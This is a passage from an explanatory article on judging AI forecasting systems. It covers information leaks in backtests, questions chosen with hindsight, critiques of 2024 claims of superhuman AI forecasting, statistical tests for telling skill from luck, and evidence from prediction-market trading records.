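- A 2016 article was unchanged, but a list of related stories beside it mentioned a North Korean missile launch in December 2023.
- A page that gave its last update as 2020 mentioned Finland joining NATO in 2023.
- A timeline of conflict between the US and Iran ran to 2025 without a war, which all but settled whether there would be one by 2024.

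They then gave a language model different sets of pages for 93 questions from 2025:

| Pages supplied | Brier score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.244 |
| Pages with no later information | 0.242 |
| Pages that revealed the answer or strongly hinted at it | 0.108 |

The legitimate pages barely helped, and without leaks the model did little better than answering 50% every time. Nearly all of its apparent skill therefore came from leaks. This is close to a worst case, because El Lahib and colleagues chose questions for which Google had returned a page that gave away the answer.

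Saving old copies of web pages solves only part of the problem, because today's search engines rank old pages using today's knowledge. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6" among pages from before 2020, results about US politics appeared prominently, although the date had no strong link with politics until the events of January 6, 2021. When they searched for "wuhan" among pages from before December 2018, the prominent results included the city's Institute of Virology, which became famous only with COVID-19.

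Deleting every article that contains later information can also make a test too easy. An article that was later updated may originally have pointed towards the wrong outcome, and deleting it removes misleading evidence that a live forecaster would have had to deal with.

### Questions chosen with hindsight

A backtest uses only questions that have already resolved, and that fact can reveal the answer. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a time traveller from 2035 who asks whether we will find alien life before 2040 and already knows the answer. It must be yes, because a "no" couldn't be certain until 2040. Similarly, a tester in 2025 might reuse an old question about whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to 100. She could not have turned 100 before 2026, so a question already settled in 2025 had to resolve No. At least 3.8% of the questions in one dataset, from a 2024 paper by Danny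 Halawi and colleagues, had resolved early in this way. In another dataset, at least 10% were trivial for a forecaster who knew when they had resolved.

The problem is worse when developers use a language model to turn news stories into questions, because newspapers mostly report things that happened. One such question was whether a body would be found in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit in early November 2024, which hardly anyone would ask unless it had happened.

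Paleka and colleagues tested how much such wording reveals about the answers by training a small language model from 2021 on earlier questions in the same dataset, without giving it any news. It answered more than 80% of the later yes-or-no questions correctly, while giving the same answer every time would have scored 50%. The same method scored only 55% on Metaculus questions, which people write in advance.

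Carefully filtering the questions helps. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, had a second language model check questions generated from news, rewrite any that revealed the answer, and discard those it couldn't repair. When they trained a forecaster on the unfiltered questions, its forecasts got worse, possibly because it had learned to look for clues in the wording.

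### Repeated tuning on the same period

Developers can also overfit to a past period even if no articles leak. Suppose a developer tries 20 equally good prompts on the same questions, and chance alone moves each Brier score by about 0.01. If those errors are independent, the best prompt will look about 0.019 better than average, and the advantage will vanish on new questions.

Events that affect many questions at once make this worse. Paleka and colleagues imagine a hidden coin that decides whether every later coin flip has a two-thirds or a one-third chance of heads. An honest forecaster gives heads a 50% chance each time and gets an average logarithmic score of −0.69 (higher is better). Someone who always gives heads a two-thirds chance averages −0.64 if the hidden coin favours heads and −0.87 if it doesn't. Her expected score of −0.75 is worse than the honest forecaster's, but she beats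 the honest forecaster whenever the hidden coin favours heads.

The result of the 2024 US presidential election affected the answers to many questions about 2025. A developer who tunes prompts on that year will tend to keep those that happen to make the model forecast as if the right candidate had won. Testing on several periods with different forecast dates reduces the problem. Chandak and colleagues also did not use their test questions, from May to August 2025, until they had finished building their system.

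### The "superhuman" claims of 2024

In 2024, four papers reported that language models could forecast about as well as people, or better. The boldest claim came from the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, which announced a bot called FiveThirtyNine that September. The bot's developers wrote in *AI forecasting bots incoming* that GPT-4o, given some prompts and a news search, did better than experienced forecasters and about as well as crowds of them. They considered this superhuman.

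Readers soon found leaks. The announcement had used an Israeli attack on Iran as an example, so one reader searched Google for that phrase with a cutoff of October 1, 2023. The first result was dated August 2022 but included updates from April 2024. Halawi reran the bot on 324 newer questions, where it scored 0.195 against the human crowd's 0.141. He also noticed that GPT-4o could name the person who became Speaker of the US House in late October 2023, the subject of one test question.

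The bot's forecasts weren't even consistent. It gave Iran a 35% chance of having a nuclear weapon before 2030 but only 30% before 2040.

FutureSearch's *Contra papers claiming superhuman AI forecasting* criticised all four papers. The company builds AI forecasters and acknowledged a conflict of interest, but most of its objections are easy to check:

- FiveThirtyNine beat the human crowd only after a statistical correction that its developers hadn't applied to the crowd.
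- Schoenegger and colleagues used only 31 questions and counted Brier scores within 0.081 of each other as equivalent. The human crowd scored 0.19, so answering 50% every time would have counted as human-level.
- Hsieh and colleagues compared human forecasts from April 15, 2024 with AI forecasts made later, relying on Google's date filter to hide the intervening news.
- Halawi and colleagues did the most careful work, but their system scored 0.179 against the crowd's 0.149. FutureSearch considered that a large gap, although the paper's title spoke of "approaching human-level forecasting".

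In live Metaculus tournaments, bots clearly trailed the Pro forecasters until mid-2025 and had nearly caught up by 2026. Alexander judged in July 2026 that the best bots and humans were too close to rank, with bots perhaps slightly ahead in finance and humans in everything else. These later results don't show that the 2024 claims were right, because the newer bots use much better models.

### Can testers measure a leak and correct for it?

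Testers usually check for memorization by comparing a model's scores on events before and after its training cutoff, and suspect it if the model did much better on the earlier ones. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) made a similar comparison where memorization was impossible. It scored five leading models only on ForecastBench questions that had resolved at least 30 days after each model's cutoff. Four of the five still did significantly better on the earlier half of these questions, by up to 0.061 Brier points relative to the crowd.

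A model can legitimately do better on events soon after its cutoff than on later ones, likely because its knowledge goes out of date. Zhang and Stadie prove that forecasts and outcomes alone can't separate this effect from leakage, however many questions there are. Equal scores before and after the cutoff don't prove that a test is free of leakage, either.

They also model partial memory, in which a leak pulls the forecast some of the way towards the outcome:

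Leaked forecast = (1 − w) × honest forecast + w × outcome

A leak that moves a forecast a fraction w of the way to the truth removes a fraction w(2 − w) of its Brier score. Suppose that, without the leak, a model would give 40% to an event that then happened, for a Brier score of 0.36. With w at 0.5, the forecast rises to 70% and the score falls to 0.09, a reduction of three-quarters, so even a vague memory can distort a backtest. The absolute reduction is largest when the outcome was a surprise.

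Testers can estimate the leak by comparing the model under test with a clean model that has seen none of the outcomes. Suppose the model under test scores 0.15 on questions from before its cutoff and 0.20 on later ones, where lower is better, while the clean model scores 0.18 and 0.20. The clean model's change of 0.02 reflects differences between the questions and the ageing of its knowledge. The tested model's score changed by 0.05, so the remaining 0.03 is the estimated leak, and adding it to 0.15 gives an adjusted score of 0.18. This works only if the two models' knowledge ages in the same way. Another method looks for a sudden jump in error at the cutoff, since accuracy should change gradually if there is no leak.

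Zhang and Stadie tested their methods by deliberately leaking outcomes to a model. They trained two copies of the model on matching articles about 988 forecasting questions, but only one copy's articles stated the outcomes. One article per question improved that copy's Brier score by about 0.01, 16 articles by about 0.04, and 64 by 0.063. The jump method detected the leak but estimated it at 0.052, about twice the true average of 0.024. Most of the leaked outcomes were No, so the copy also learned to lean towards No. This made its forecasts on later questions worse and exaggerated the jump.

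Among commercial models, only GPT-5.5 showed a clear jump, of 0.078 (95% interval 0.057 to 0.124), and that estimate included just 60 questions from before the cutoff. A second method detected no significant leakage in five other models, but it could reliably detect only leaks of about 0.05 to 0.10. It could easily have missed a leak of 0.04, which is twice the gap between the superforecasters and the best AI system on ForecastBench's market questions in April 2026.

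### Base rates before and after the cutoff

The September 2026 study of Polymarket questions by Li and colleagues shows how hard such comparisons are to interpret. In addition to the later questions described above, they gave the same six models about 1,500 questions that had resolved by the end of 2024, before any of the Claude models' cutoffs. They calculated a separate base rate for each period, which scored about 0.233 on the earlier questions and 0.216 on the later ones.

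| Model | Brier, earlier | Lead over base rate | Brier, later | Lead over base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.196 | 0.037 | 0.186 | 0.030 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.220 | 0.013 | 0.189 | 0.028 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.211 | 0.022 | 0.183 | 0.033 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.211 | 0.022 | 0.192 | 0.024 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.231 | 0.002 | 0.210 | 0.006 |
| Qwen 7B | 0.264 | −0.031 | 0.234 | −0.018 |

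Every model had a better Brier score on the later questions, but so did the base rate, because the later outcomes were more lopsided. Three of the four Claude models also beat the base rate by more on the later questions. This is evidence against extensive memorization, but it doesn't rule out a smaller leak, since the earlier questions may have been harder in ways the base rate doesn't capture.

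Memory may have helped the Claude models on prominent events. On the earlier questions, they did better on the most heavily traded third of markets than on the least traded third, while on the later questions they did worse on the most heavily traded third. But Qwen 32B had the same pattern, and Li and colleagues say that both periods came after its cutoff, so memory is probably not the whole explanation.

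The later group also included some questions whose answers a model could have learned in training. About 480 of Sonnet 4.6's 1,152 questions in that group had resolved before its January 2026 cutoff. It still did no better than Sonnet 4.5 on the questions both had answered.

### Recording the evidence while questions are open

A more reliable approach is to save search results before anyone knows the outcome. In *FORECASTGYM*, Tao, Li and Fan (2026) did this for 150 questions from Polymarket and Kalshi, starting on September 14, 2026. Every two days they sent queries to four commercial search services and stored the results, about 131,000 in all. They could replay these results to any model after the questions had resolved, as if it were forecasting live.

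They also measured what they would have got by searching afterwards. For 60 settled questions, they repeated the original queries with each service's date filter switched on, and had Gemini 3.8 Flash forecast from three of the sets of results:

| Evidence | Questions with the outcome all but stated | Gemini's Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Saved live (Tavily) | 10% | 0.224 |
| Searched later, Serper (Google results) | 43% | 0.194 |
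| Searched later, Tavily | 60% | 0.137 |
| Searched later, Exa | 92% | 0.080 |

The 10% for the live results are mostly false alarms and facts that were already public. Across all 144 scored questions, the market price just before the events had a Brier score of 0.176. Using the saved evidence, every model Tao and colleagues tested did worse than the market, with scores from 0.208 to 0.244. A developer who had instead searched with Tavily or Exa after the events could have concluded that Gemini easily beat the market.

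The method needs a constant supply of new questions, because each batch is safe only for models released before it opened. The replay also tests how well a model interprets a fixed set of search results, not how well it searches, so anyone testing a new search strategy has to collect live evidence again.

Another option is to use today's web but hide later information. *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting* (2026) describes a filter that does this with a language model, and five models' scores got substantially worse with the filter on. But *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* points out that the filter reads each question's answer, so what it hides may depend on the outcome.

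### Which conclusions survive a moderate leak?

Backtests are still useful because detecting a small improvement takes many questions. Suppose the difference between the Brier scores of two versions of a system has a standard deviation of 0.15 per question. A developer then needs about 1,800 independent questions for an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement of 0.01. Metaculus's spring 2026 tournament had 297 usable questions, so a live test would take about six seasons of that size, while a backtest could take a day.

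A **loss to the baseline** usually still holds even if later information leaked into the test, because leaks tend to help the model. The AIA Forecaster did worse than the market in its larger backtest, and any leak probably made that loss look smaller. Halawi's 2024 system also lost to the human crowd, despite possible leaks.

A comparison of two prompts with the same model and the same articles is often still valid too, since both prompts benefit from the same leaks. But the leaks can hide real differences. If they pull both sets of forecasts halfway to the truth, a true difference of 0.02 shrinks to 0.005.

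Backtests are much less reliable for comparing different search tools or models with different cutoffs. When the search results contained leaks, Gemini scored 0.057 better with Exa than with Tavily, but on evidence saved live the difference was only 0.005. A developer who used a backtest to pick a search tool could choose the one that leaks most.

A **narrow win over the market or human forecasters** doesn't survive, because a modest leak can be larger than the margin.

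Leaks also distort **calibration**. Suppose a model would give each of a set of events a 40% chance without leaks, but leaks pull each forecast halfway to the outcome. Its forecasts become 70% for the events that happen and 20% for those that don't. Because every event forecast at 70% happens and none forecast at 20% does, a developer might adjust those forecasts to nearly 100% and 0%. That adjustment would make the model wildly overconfident on live questions.

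## When does a good record show skill and not luck?

Testing on live questions rules out most leaks, but a forecaster can still do well by luck. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, gives an example in which every question is a coin toss. Ann always answers 50%, while Ben always answers 40% or 60%. Ben's expected Brier score is worse by 0.01, yet he has a 16% chance of beating Ann over 100 questions and a 2% chance over 400.

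### Testing the difference between two forecasters

The usual test subtracts one forecaster's score from the other's on each question. It then compares the average difference with its standard error, which is the typical size of the chance error in that average:

t = average difference / (standard deviation of the differences / √n)

Here n is the number of questions. If two forecasters are equally good, t falls outside the range from −2 to 2 about 5% of the time.

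In spring 2026, Metaculus's bot team averaged −1.25 points against the Pros over 99 questions, with a 95% interval from −4.87 to 2.37. That interval implies a standard error of 1.82 points and a standard deviation of about 18 points per question. The average is only 0.69 standard errors below zero, and Metaculus reports a one-sided p-value of 0.247, so the gap could easily be luck.

Economists use a version of this test that Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano proposed in 1995, which allows for forecasts that overlap in time. Someone who forecasts a price four weeks ahead, every week for a year, makes 52 forecasts, but a surprise in any one week affects four of them. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, give a formula for the variance to use when forecasts are k periods ahead:

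Variance = γ₀ + 2(γ₁ + γ₂ + … + γₖ₋₁)

γ₀ is the ordinary variance of the score differences, and γⱼ is the covariance between differences j periods apart. If γ₀ is 1 and the three covariances are 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25, the variance is 4. The standard error is then twice what the simple formula gives, and the 52 forecasts are worth only 13 independent ones.

MacKay also derives a shortcut for Brier scores. If two people's forecasts typically differ by δ, the standard error of the difference between their average scores over n questions is at most δ/√n. If the forecasts differ by 10 percentage points and there are 100 questions, this bound is 0.01, so a lead of less than 0.02 is unconvincing. He applied a similar rule to his own victory in his mathematics department's tournament for the 2010 World Cup. He had won by 0.002 over 64 matches, against a colleague who had copied the bookmakers' odds,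 and concluded he had probably been lucky.

### How many questions are enough?

For an 80% chance of detecting a true gap at the 5% level, a test needs about this many questions:

n = (2.8 × standard deviation / gap)²

The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, for the significance level, and 0.84, for the 80% chance. With the spring standard deviation of 18 points, the formula gives:

| True gap between the teams | Questions needed | Chance of detecting it with 99 questions |
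|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 26 | Nearly 100% |
| 5 points | 100 | 78% |
| 2 points | 650 | 19% |
| 1 point | 2,600 | 8% |

Detecting a one-point gap would therefore take about 26 seasons of that length. If scores varied as much as in the second quarter of 2025, when the standard deviation was about 42 points, detecting that gap would take about 14,000 questions.

When a test has so little chance of detecting a small gap, failing to find one is weak evidence that none exists. Metaculus warns that its spring result "should not be confused with a tie". An equivalence test can provide evidence for a tie. The tester sets a margin in advance, which is the largest gap that would be too small to matter, and calls the teams equivalent only if the data rule out a larger gap in either direction. This means checking that the 90% interval for the gap lies entirely within the margin. The interval is 90%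 because the procedure combines two one-sided tests, each at the 5% level.

Suppose the margin is 5 points, roughly the difference between giving the outcome an 80% chance and a 76% chance. The 90% interval for spring runs from −4.3 to 1.8, so the teams would pass. The summer average was even closer to zero, at −0.26, but less precise. Its 90% interval runs from about −5.5 to 5, so the teams would narrowly fail.

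The spring pass isn't a valid result because Metaculus didn't announce a margin beforehand, and anyone can choose a margin of 5 points after seeing that 4.3 is enough to pass. A strict margin also takes a lot of data. With a margin of 2 points, two truly equal teams would need about 700 questions for an 80% chance of passing.

### Questions that share a cause

These calculations treat the questions as independent, which they often aren't. Suppose 100 questions fall into ten groups of ten, such as ten questions about each of ten elections, and the score differences within a group have a correlation of 0.3. The effective number of questions is

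Effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where m is the size of each group and ρ is the correlation. Here it is 100/3.7, or about 27. The standard error is almost twice as large as it would be with 100 independent questions. A cautious tester can average the differences within each group and treat each group as a single observation.

Questions about AI progress are an extreme case because their outcomes tend to move together. If the correlation between benchmarks in the same year is 0.6, five benchmarks provide about as much evidence as 1.5 independent questions, and even a thousand provide less than 1.7 would. Asking about five benchmarks in each of ten years is equivalent to asking about 15 independent questions, if the years are independent of each other. A forecaster's record on AI therefore becomes better evidence mainly by covering more years, not more benchmarks.

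Comparing two forecasters on the same questions doesn't solve this problem if they disagree about the shared cause. If one expects faster progress than the other, that forecaster will win on nearly every benchmark in a fast year. In the 2022 tournament, domain experts gave higher probabilities than superforecasters to all four of the AI outcomes described earlier, so their four wins may be little more evidence of skill than a single win.

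A single outcome can make thousands of records look good. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) reports that 50.6% of traders in strongly Republican US zip codes finished with a profit, compared with 33.7% in strongly Democratic ones. Profits were higher where the vote had shifted towards Donald Trump since 2020. Traders there had bought more Trump contracts, which paid out when he won. Profits were not higher in places that had long been Republican, although they should have been if Republican areas had better forecasters.

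The way a tester groups questions can even reverse a result. An election with 20 candidates may have 20 contracts, but it is one event. *The Favorite-Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (2026) examined purchases of Polymarket contracts on unlikely outcomes. The average return on these purchases was negative when every contract counted equally, but positive when every event counted equally.

### The best of many forecasters

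If 100 equally skilled forecasters enter a tournament and their errors are independent, the best of them should finish about 2.5 standard errors above the average by luck alone. A lead that large would have a p-value of about 0.01 if the tester had picked that forecaster in advance.

GreeneiBot2 won the spring 2026 bot tournament with an average peer score of 18.9, where 0 is average, and a standard error of about 1.9. If all 173 bots were equally good, luck would put the best one about 2.7 standard errors above average, or roughly 5 points. GreeneiBot2 was about ten standard errors above average, so it was almost certainly better than a typical bot. The runner-up, Preseen-Atlas, scored 18.3, and a gap of 0.6 points is too small to show which of the two was better.

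The Bonferroni correction, the simplest correction for multiple tests, divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. With 100 forecasters, a p-value must be below 0.0005 instead of 0.05. This keeps the chance of any false positive below 5%, but it misses many skilled forecasters. So the lack of a clear winner among the 527 forecasters tested against the market on ForecastBench doesn't prove that none of them can beat it.

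A less strict approach controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the forecasters identified as skilled. Suppose 10 of 100 forecasters really beat the baseline, the rest only match it, and each test has an 80% chance of detecting real skill. At the 5% level, about 8 skilled forecasters and 4.5 lucky ones will be identified as skilled, so more than a third of those identified will be false positives.

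The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure reduces that share to 5%. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the one at rank k with 0.05 × k/100. Every forecaster up to the last one below the threshold passes:

| Rank | p-value | Threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0003 | 0.0005 | Pass |
| 2 | 0.0008 | 0.0010 | Pass |
| 3 | 0.0013 | 0.0015 | Pass |
| 4 | 0.0018 | 0.0020 | Pass |
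| 5 | 0.0120 | 0.0025 | Fail |

If the remaining p-values also exceed their thresholds, four forecasters pass. Only one would have passed the Bonferroni correction. The 5% guarantee holds if the tests are independent. Benjamini and Yekutieli's stricter version allows for any dependence between tests, but it divides these thresholds by about 5.2, so none of the five would pass.

Neither version helps if the p-values are wrong. In *Beyond Profit Rankings*, Jia and Sun (2026) simulated traders whose bets were related through shared events, then used the stricter version to look for skill. The false discovery rate was 0.4% to 0.6% when the tests correctly accounted for the shared events, but 12.5% to 39.4% when they treated the bets as independent.

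Another method, the reality check that the economist Halbert White published in 2000, tests the winner directly. The tester adjusts every forecaster's record so that its average lead over the baseline is zero. She then draws many random samples of questions from the adjusted records, keeping related questions together, and notes the largest lead in each sample. If the winner's real lead is larger than 95% of these largest leads, luck is an unlikely explanation. The method also handles near-duplicates well. A set of 100 slight variations on five systems has far fewer chances to be lucky than 100 unrelated entries, so the largest leads in the samples will be smaller.

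### Why the most accurate forecaster may not win

The winner of a large tournament may not be among the most skilled entrants. In *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, Aldous (2019) simulated tournaments with 100 questions and 300 contestants, whose typical errors in estimating the true probabilities ranged evenly from 0 to 30 percentage points. The winner was most often around the 100th most accurate contestant, and the very best never won.

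Accuracy did help in one-on-one comparisons. A contestant with a typical error of 10 points beat one with a typical error of 15 points 78% of the time. But the most accurate contestants gave nearly the same forecasts, so they got nearly the same score. Less accurate contestants gave more varied forecasts, and among a hundred or so of them, a few happened to err mostly toward the actual outcomes.

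The effect is easiest to see when every true probability is 50%. A perfect forecaster then gets a Brier score of exactly 0.25. Contestants who answer 30% or 70% at random average 0.29, with a standard deviation of 0.018, so any one of them is very unlikely to beat the perfect forecaster. But with 300 contestants, Aldous expects the winner to score around 0.23, which is better than the perfect forecaster's score because lower Brier scores are better.

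The paradox depends on some contestants being almost perfect. When Aldous raised everyone's error by 15 points, the more accurate contestants were more likely to win, though less reliably than you might expect. He also assumed that contestants' errors were independent. Real forecasters read the same news and tend to be wrong in the same direction, so they have fewer separate chances to get lucky.

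### When a model contains its baseline

The usual test can also be too harsh on a model that contains its baseline. For example, an exchange-rate model that adds interest rates to a no-change forecast becomes the no-change forecast if the coefficient on interest rates is zero. Even if interest rates don't help predict exchange rates, the estimated coefficient won't be exactly zero, so it adds noise to the forecasts. The model should then have larger errors than the baseline, not equal ones.

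A test at the 10% level should wrongly favour a useless model 10% of the time. *Approximately Normal Tests for Equal Predictive Accuracy in Nested Models* (Clark and West, 2006) reports simulations of one-step forecasts in which the ordinary test typically did so less than 1% of the time. A test that so rarely favours the larger model will also miss many models that contain useful information.

Their correction removes the expected noise:

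Adjusted difference = baseline's squared error − (model's squared error − average squared gap between the two forecasts)

Suppose the baseline's mean squared error is 9.0, the model's is 9.1, and the average squared gap between their forecasts is 0.5. The raw difference is −0.1, but the adjusted difference is 0.4. If its standard error is 0.2, the adjusted difference is significant, even though the model's forecasts had the larger error.

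This is evidence that interest rates contain useful information, but it doesn't show that anyone should use the model's forecasts. The same issue arises when an analyst fits a mix of a market price and an AI forecast, because the mix contains the price as a special case. But the ordinary difference in scores is the right measure for someone deciding whether to rely on the forecasts an AI system has already submitted.

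### Judging forecasters only on surprises

After a financial crisis or an AI breakthrough, people naturally ask who predicted it. Lerch and colleagues call the resulting problem the forecaster's dilemma. They simulated 10,000 outcomes, each the sum of a predictable part and an unpredictable part with twice the variance. One forecaster knew the predictable part. Another always forecast the long-run average. An "extremist" knew the predictable part but always added 2.5 to it. The table shows their average absolute errors:

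| Forecaster | All outcomes | Highest 5% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the predictable part | 0.64 | 1.35 |
| Always forecasts the average | 0.80 | 2.04 |
| Extremist | 2.51 | 1.16 |

The extremist was by far the worst forecaster overall but the best on extreme outcomes. Those outcomes were extreme mainly because the unpredictable part happened to be large, and a forecaster who always adds 2.5 will be close whenever that happens. The extremist loses this advantage when outcomes are highly predictable, because a good forecaster can then anticipate the extreme ones.

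Giving extra weight to events that happened is a milder form of the same mistake. Suppose judges count a question five times as heavily if the event occurs. A forecaster who believes the chance is 10% gets her best expected Brier score by answering 36%. Judges can legitimately emphasize extremes by scoring every forecast, but only on the probabilities it gives to extreme values. On one such measure, where lower is better, the extremist in the simulation scores 0.575 and the well-informed forecaster scores 0.018.

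Tichy (2023), in *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma*, recommends grouping forecasts by predicted value rather than by outcome. If a supermarket checks only its forecasts for products that sold nothing, it will find that every one was too high, because a forecast of average sales can't be below zero. If it instead checks all products with a forecast of two sales, their actual sales should average about two.

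Top forecasters gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Problem in 2026, and AI then solved one. To judge that forecast, a tester should collect all the unrelated events that the same people gave about a 5% chance. If about one in 20 happened, this miss is no evidence of a general flaw. If three out of 20 happened, their 5% forecasts may be too low, though even if the true chance were 5%, three or more of 20 events would happen by luck about 8% of the time.

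### Skipped questions and winner-take-all prizes

Forecasters who choose which questions to answer can also have misleading records. Two bots in the spring 2026 tournament had average scores good enough for the top five, but one had answered only 51 of the 297 questions and the other 137. The standard error of an average over 51 questions is about 2.4 times as large as over 297, so a high average is much more likely to be luck. Metaculus therefore ranks bots by total points. Another option is to fill each gap with the baseline's forecast, so that skipping a question doesn't change a forecaster's lead over the baseline.

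A prize for first place alone gives forecasters a reason to misstate their beliefs, even under a strictly proper score. Someone in third place near the end of a contest has little to lose by forecasting 100% for an event they think is 55% likely. The leader has a reason to be overly cautious instead. When MacKay was ahead with a few World Cup games left, he made his forecasts more cautious to protect his lead.

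Gambling is more effective when the outcomes of many questions share a cause, as in Paleka and colleagues' hidden-coin example. They point out that someone forecasting US politics before a close presidential election has a better chance of topping a leaderboard if she answers every question as if one candidate had already won.

### Trading profits as evidence

A founder told Alexander that his AI had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi, a gain of about 57,000-fold. If the price of every bet equalled the true probability, any strategy without borrowing would have at most a 1-in-57,000 chance of achieving this. The gain would be overwhelming evidence of an advantage over the market if someone had picked the account on its first day.

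But Alexander heard about it only after it had succeeded, so it matters how many others tried. Polymarket has about 1.5 million trading accounts. If every account owner had started with $35 and kept risking everything on fair bets until they reached $2 million or lost it all, about 27 would have succeeded. Few people trade like that, and fees reduce the odds, so the real number of lucky millionaires should be much smaller, though we can't tell how much smaller without a count of similar attempts.

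The 57,000-fold gain also requires less forecasting skill than it seems to. Kelly bettors stake the share of their money that makes it grow fastest in the long run, which is larger when they think the price is further from the true probability. The logarithm of a Kelly bettor's total gain equals her total lead over the market in logarithmic score. Here that lead is about 11, or 0.011 per bet over 1,000 successive bets. This is about one point per question on Metaculus's scale, and detecting a lead that small would take a tournament with thousands of questions.

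Judging the claim properly would require records of the losers, including every account and strategy the company tried and, ideally, those of everyone else who attempted something similar. Polymarket's public transaction data make part of this possible. Jia and Sun found that 69% of its accounts had lost money and that the top 1% had made 89% of all profits. CBS News' *Most Polymarket users lost money betting on the U.S. midterms, report finds* describes a similar pattern in November 2026, when the top 1% of accounts took 91% of the profits from midterm bets. This concentration doesn't prove skill, because a few people who bet large sums would collect most of the winnings even if everyone were guessing.

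The record should also include fees and the prices actually paid. Suppose a system buys contracts at 50 cents that have a 52% chance of paying a dollar. It makes an average of 2 cents per contract, but a 1.5-cent fee and a purchase price one cent higher would turn that into an average loss of half a cent.

Profits also need to be compared with the risk taken. A trader who buys contracts at 95 cents when the true chance is 93% loses an average of 2 cents per contract. Yet she has a 23% chance of winning 20 independent bets in a row and showing a perfect record. A useful record would therefore show every trade, the size of each stake relative to the account, and the value of any bets still open.

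A good record may reflect a real skill other than forecasting. Quantpedia's *Who Profits from Prediction Markets?* quotes a study of 222 million trades in which picking the right side and getting a good price were almost unrelated skills. No type of trader picked winners more accurately than prices implied, and the timing of trades determined who made money. Individual traders within a type could still have been better forecasters.

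Some forecasters with good records may have known the answers already. Scripps News' *Kalshi bans ex-Congressman George Santos for life, alleging insider trading* (2026) reports that Kalshi banned Santos for betting on whether he would attend the State of the Union address. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Insider Risks in Polymarket Political Markets* looked at accounts that bet on unlikely outcomes. In markets where a group or institution decided the outcome, 18% of accounts won at least 90% of these bets, compared with 11% in markets on public outcomes such as elections. The Collective considers this hard to explain by luck or skill. Accounts that made only one or two such bets could more easily win them all, but that alone wouldn't explain the difference between the two kinds of market.

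### An advantage that lasts

The strongest evidence of skill is an advantage that persists on new questions. Luck in one round doesn't carry over to the next, so the part of a forecaster's lead that came from luck should disappear, on average. Suppose skill and luck contribute equally to the differences between forecasters' scores. A forecaster who finished 8 points above average should then finish about 4 points above it next time. The correlation between scores in the two rounds estimates skill's share, provided that luck in the two rounds has no common cause.

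Superforecasters passed a test of this kind when about 70% kept their rank the following year, although teamwork probably helped. This is reassuring because Aldous's paradox casts doubt on choosing forecasters by their tournament placing.

Roberto Gómez-Cram and three colleagues ran a similar test on Polymarket. According to The Jerusalem Post, their working paper covers 1.72 million accounts from 2023 to 2025. The researchers randomly reversed each trader's purchases and sales 10,000 times to see how often chance would do as well. Digital Today reports that the top earners and the traders who passed the test overlapped by only 12%. On a separate sample of events, about 60% of the "lucky winners" lost money, while 44% of the skilled traders qualified as skilled again. In the same test on mutual funds, only about 10% qualified again.

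That 44% is good evidence that some traders have a lasting advantage, but *Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill* (2026) notes that the separate events were chosen at random. They weren't necessarily later, so a trader whose advantage had since disappeared could still pass. The advantage also differs by market. In basketball it may come from reacting quickly to injury news, and in geopolitics from access to secret information.

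Jia and Sun tested later periods and found much weaker persistence. They selected 1,101 promising accounts and predicted whether each would make money the following week. Predictions based on whether the account had made money the week before had a skill score of 0.075 relative to the base rate. After they excluded accounts with no profit or loss in the earlier week, many of which may have been inactive, the skill score fell to 0.008. Weekly profit is a noisy measure, though, because a skilled trader can easily have a bad week.

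Copying these accounts' trades in a simulation made a profit of about $44 on 283 purchases, but would have lost about $12 without one lucky bet on a cryptocurrency. Copying them with real money lost $3 on 20 purchases. The copied traders may still be skilled, because a follower buys later and often pays more.

The evidence that AI forecasters' good records persist is promising but thin. Alexander notes that two humans and two bots from the top ten of the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup were also in the top ten partway through the summer Cup. If only the 54 or so forecasters who answered most of the spring questions were serious contenders, luck alone would produce about two repeats on average, and would produce four or more about 7% of the time. One bot from Preseen, the company behind the $2 million claim, fell from third in the spring Cup to 40th in the summer Cup. Preseen's founder told Alexander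 that he couldn't repeat the Kalshi gain on a larger scale because his AI had already taken most of the easy money.

The evidence of lasting skill is stronger for Cassi. Its bot came sixth out of 173 in Metaculus's spring tournament, and its system was the top AI entry on ForecastBench in July. The two platforms used different questions, so luck is unlikely to explain both results. The results show that Cassi is better than most other AI forecasters, but they don't show that it beats the market price.

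Whether skill persists is harder to test in bots than in human forecasters, because developers often replace a bot's underlying model between seasons but keep its name. A fair test would run one frozen version on new questions. That version's rank could still fall as rivals improve, as happened to Metaculus's o3 bot, so the test should compare its score with that of a fixed rule or the market price.

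## Is forecasting skill evidence of good strategic judgment?

Forecasting skill is only weak evidence of good strategic judgment. Strategic judgment means choosing actions under uncertainty when the choice affects the outcome and other people respond to it. The officials who set US interest rates need such judgment, but an AI system that predicts their decisions, as in the *Financial Times* test, doesn't, because its forecast has almost no effect on what they do.

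A forecast can be accurate but help very few people make a decision, such as a forecast that Summer McIntosh will probably keep her world record. Even forecasts on more important subjects may not provide the information a decision requires. A company deciding whether to cut its prices needs to forecast its sales both with and without the cut, allowing for what its rivals would do in each case. A single sales forecast doesn't separate the two cases.

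Strategy also requires someone to think of the options and the questions. Good Judgment points out that no benchmark measures skill at deciding what to ask, and says that leading language models still struggle to write clear questions. ForecastBench has only yes-or-no questions, as Bastani and colleagues acknowledge, but a manager deciding how much to produce needs an estimate of how much customers will buy. *When Do Language Models Add Value?* (2026), a study of combining model predictions with other forecasts, states that its reported gains are in accuracy, not in the quality of decisions.

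### Naive baselines for decisions

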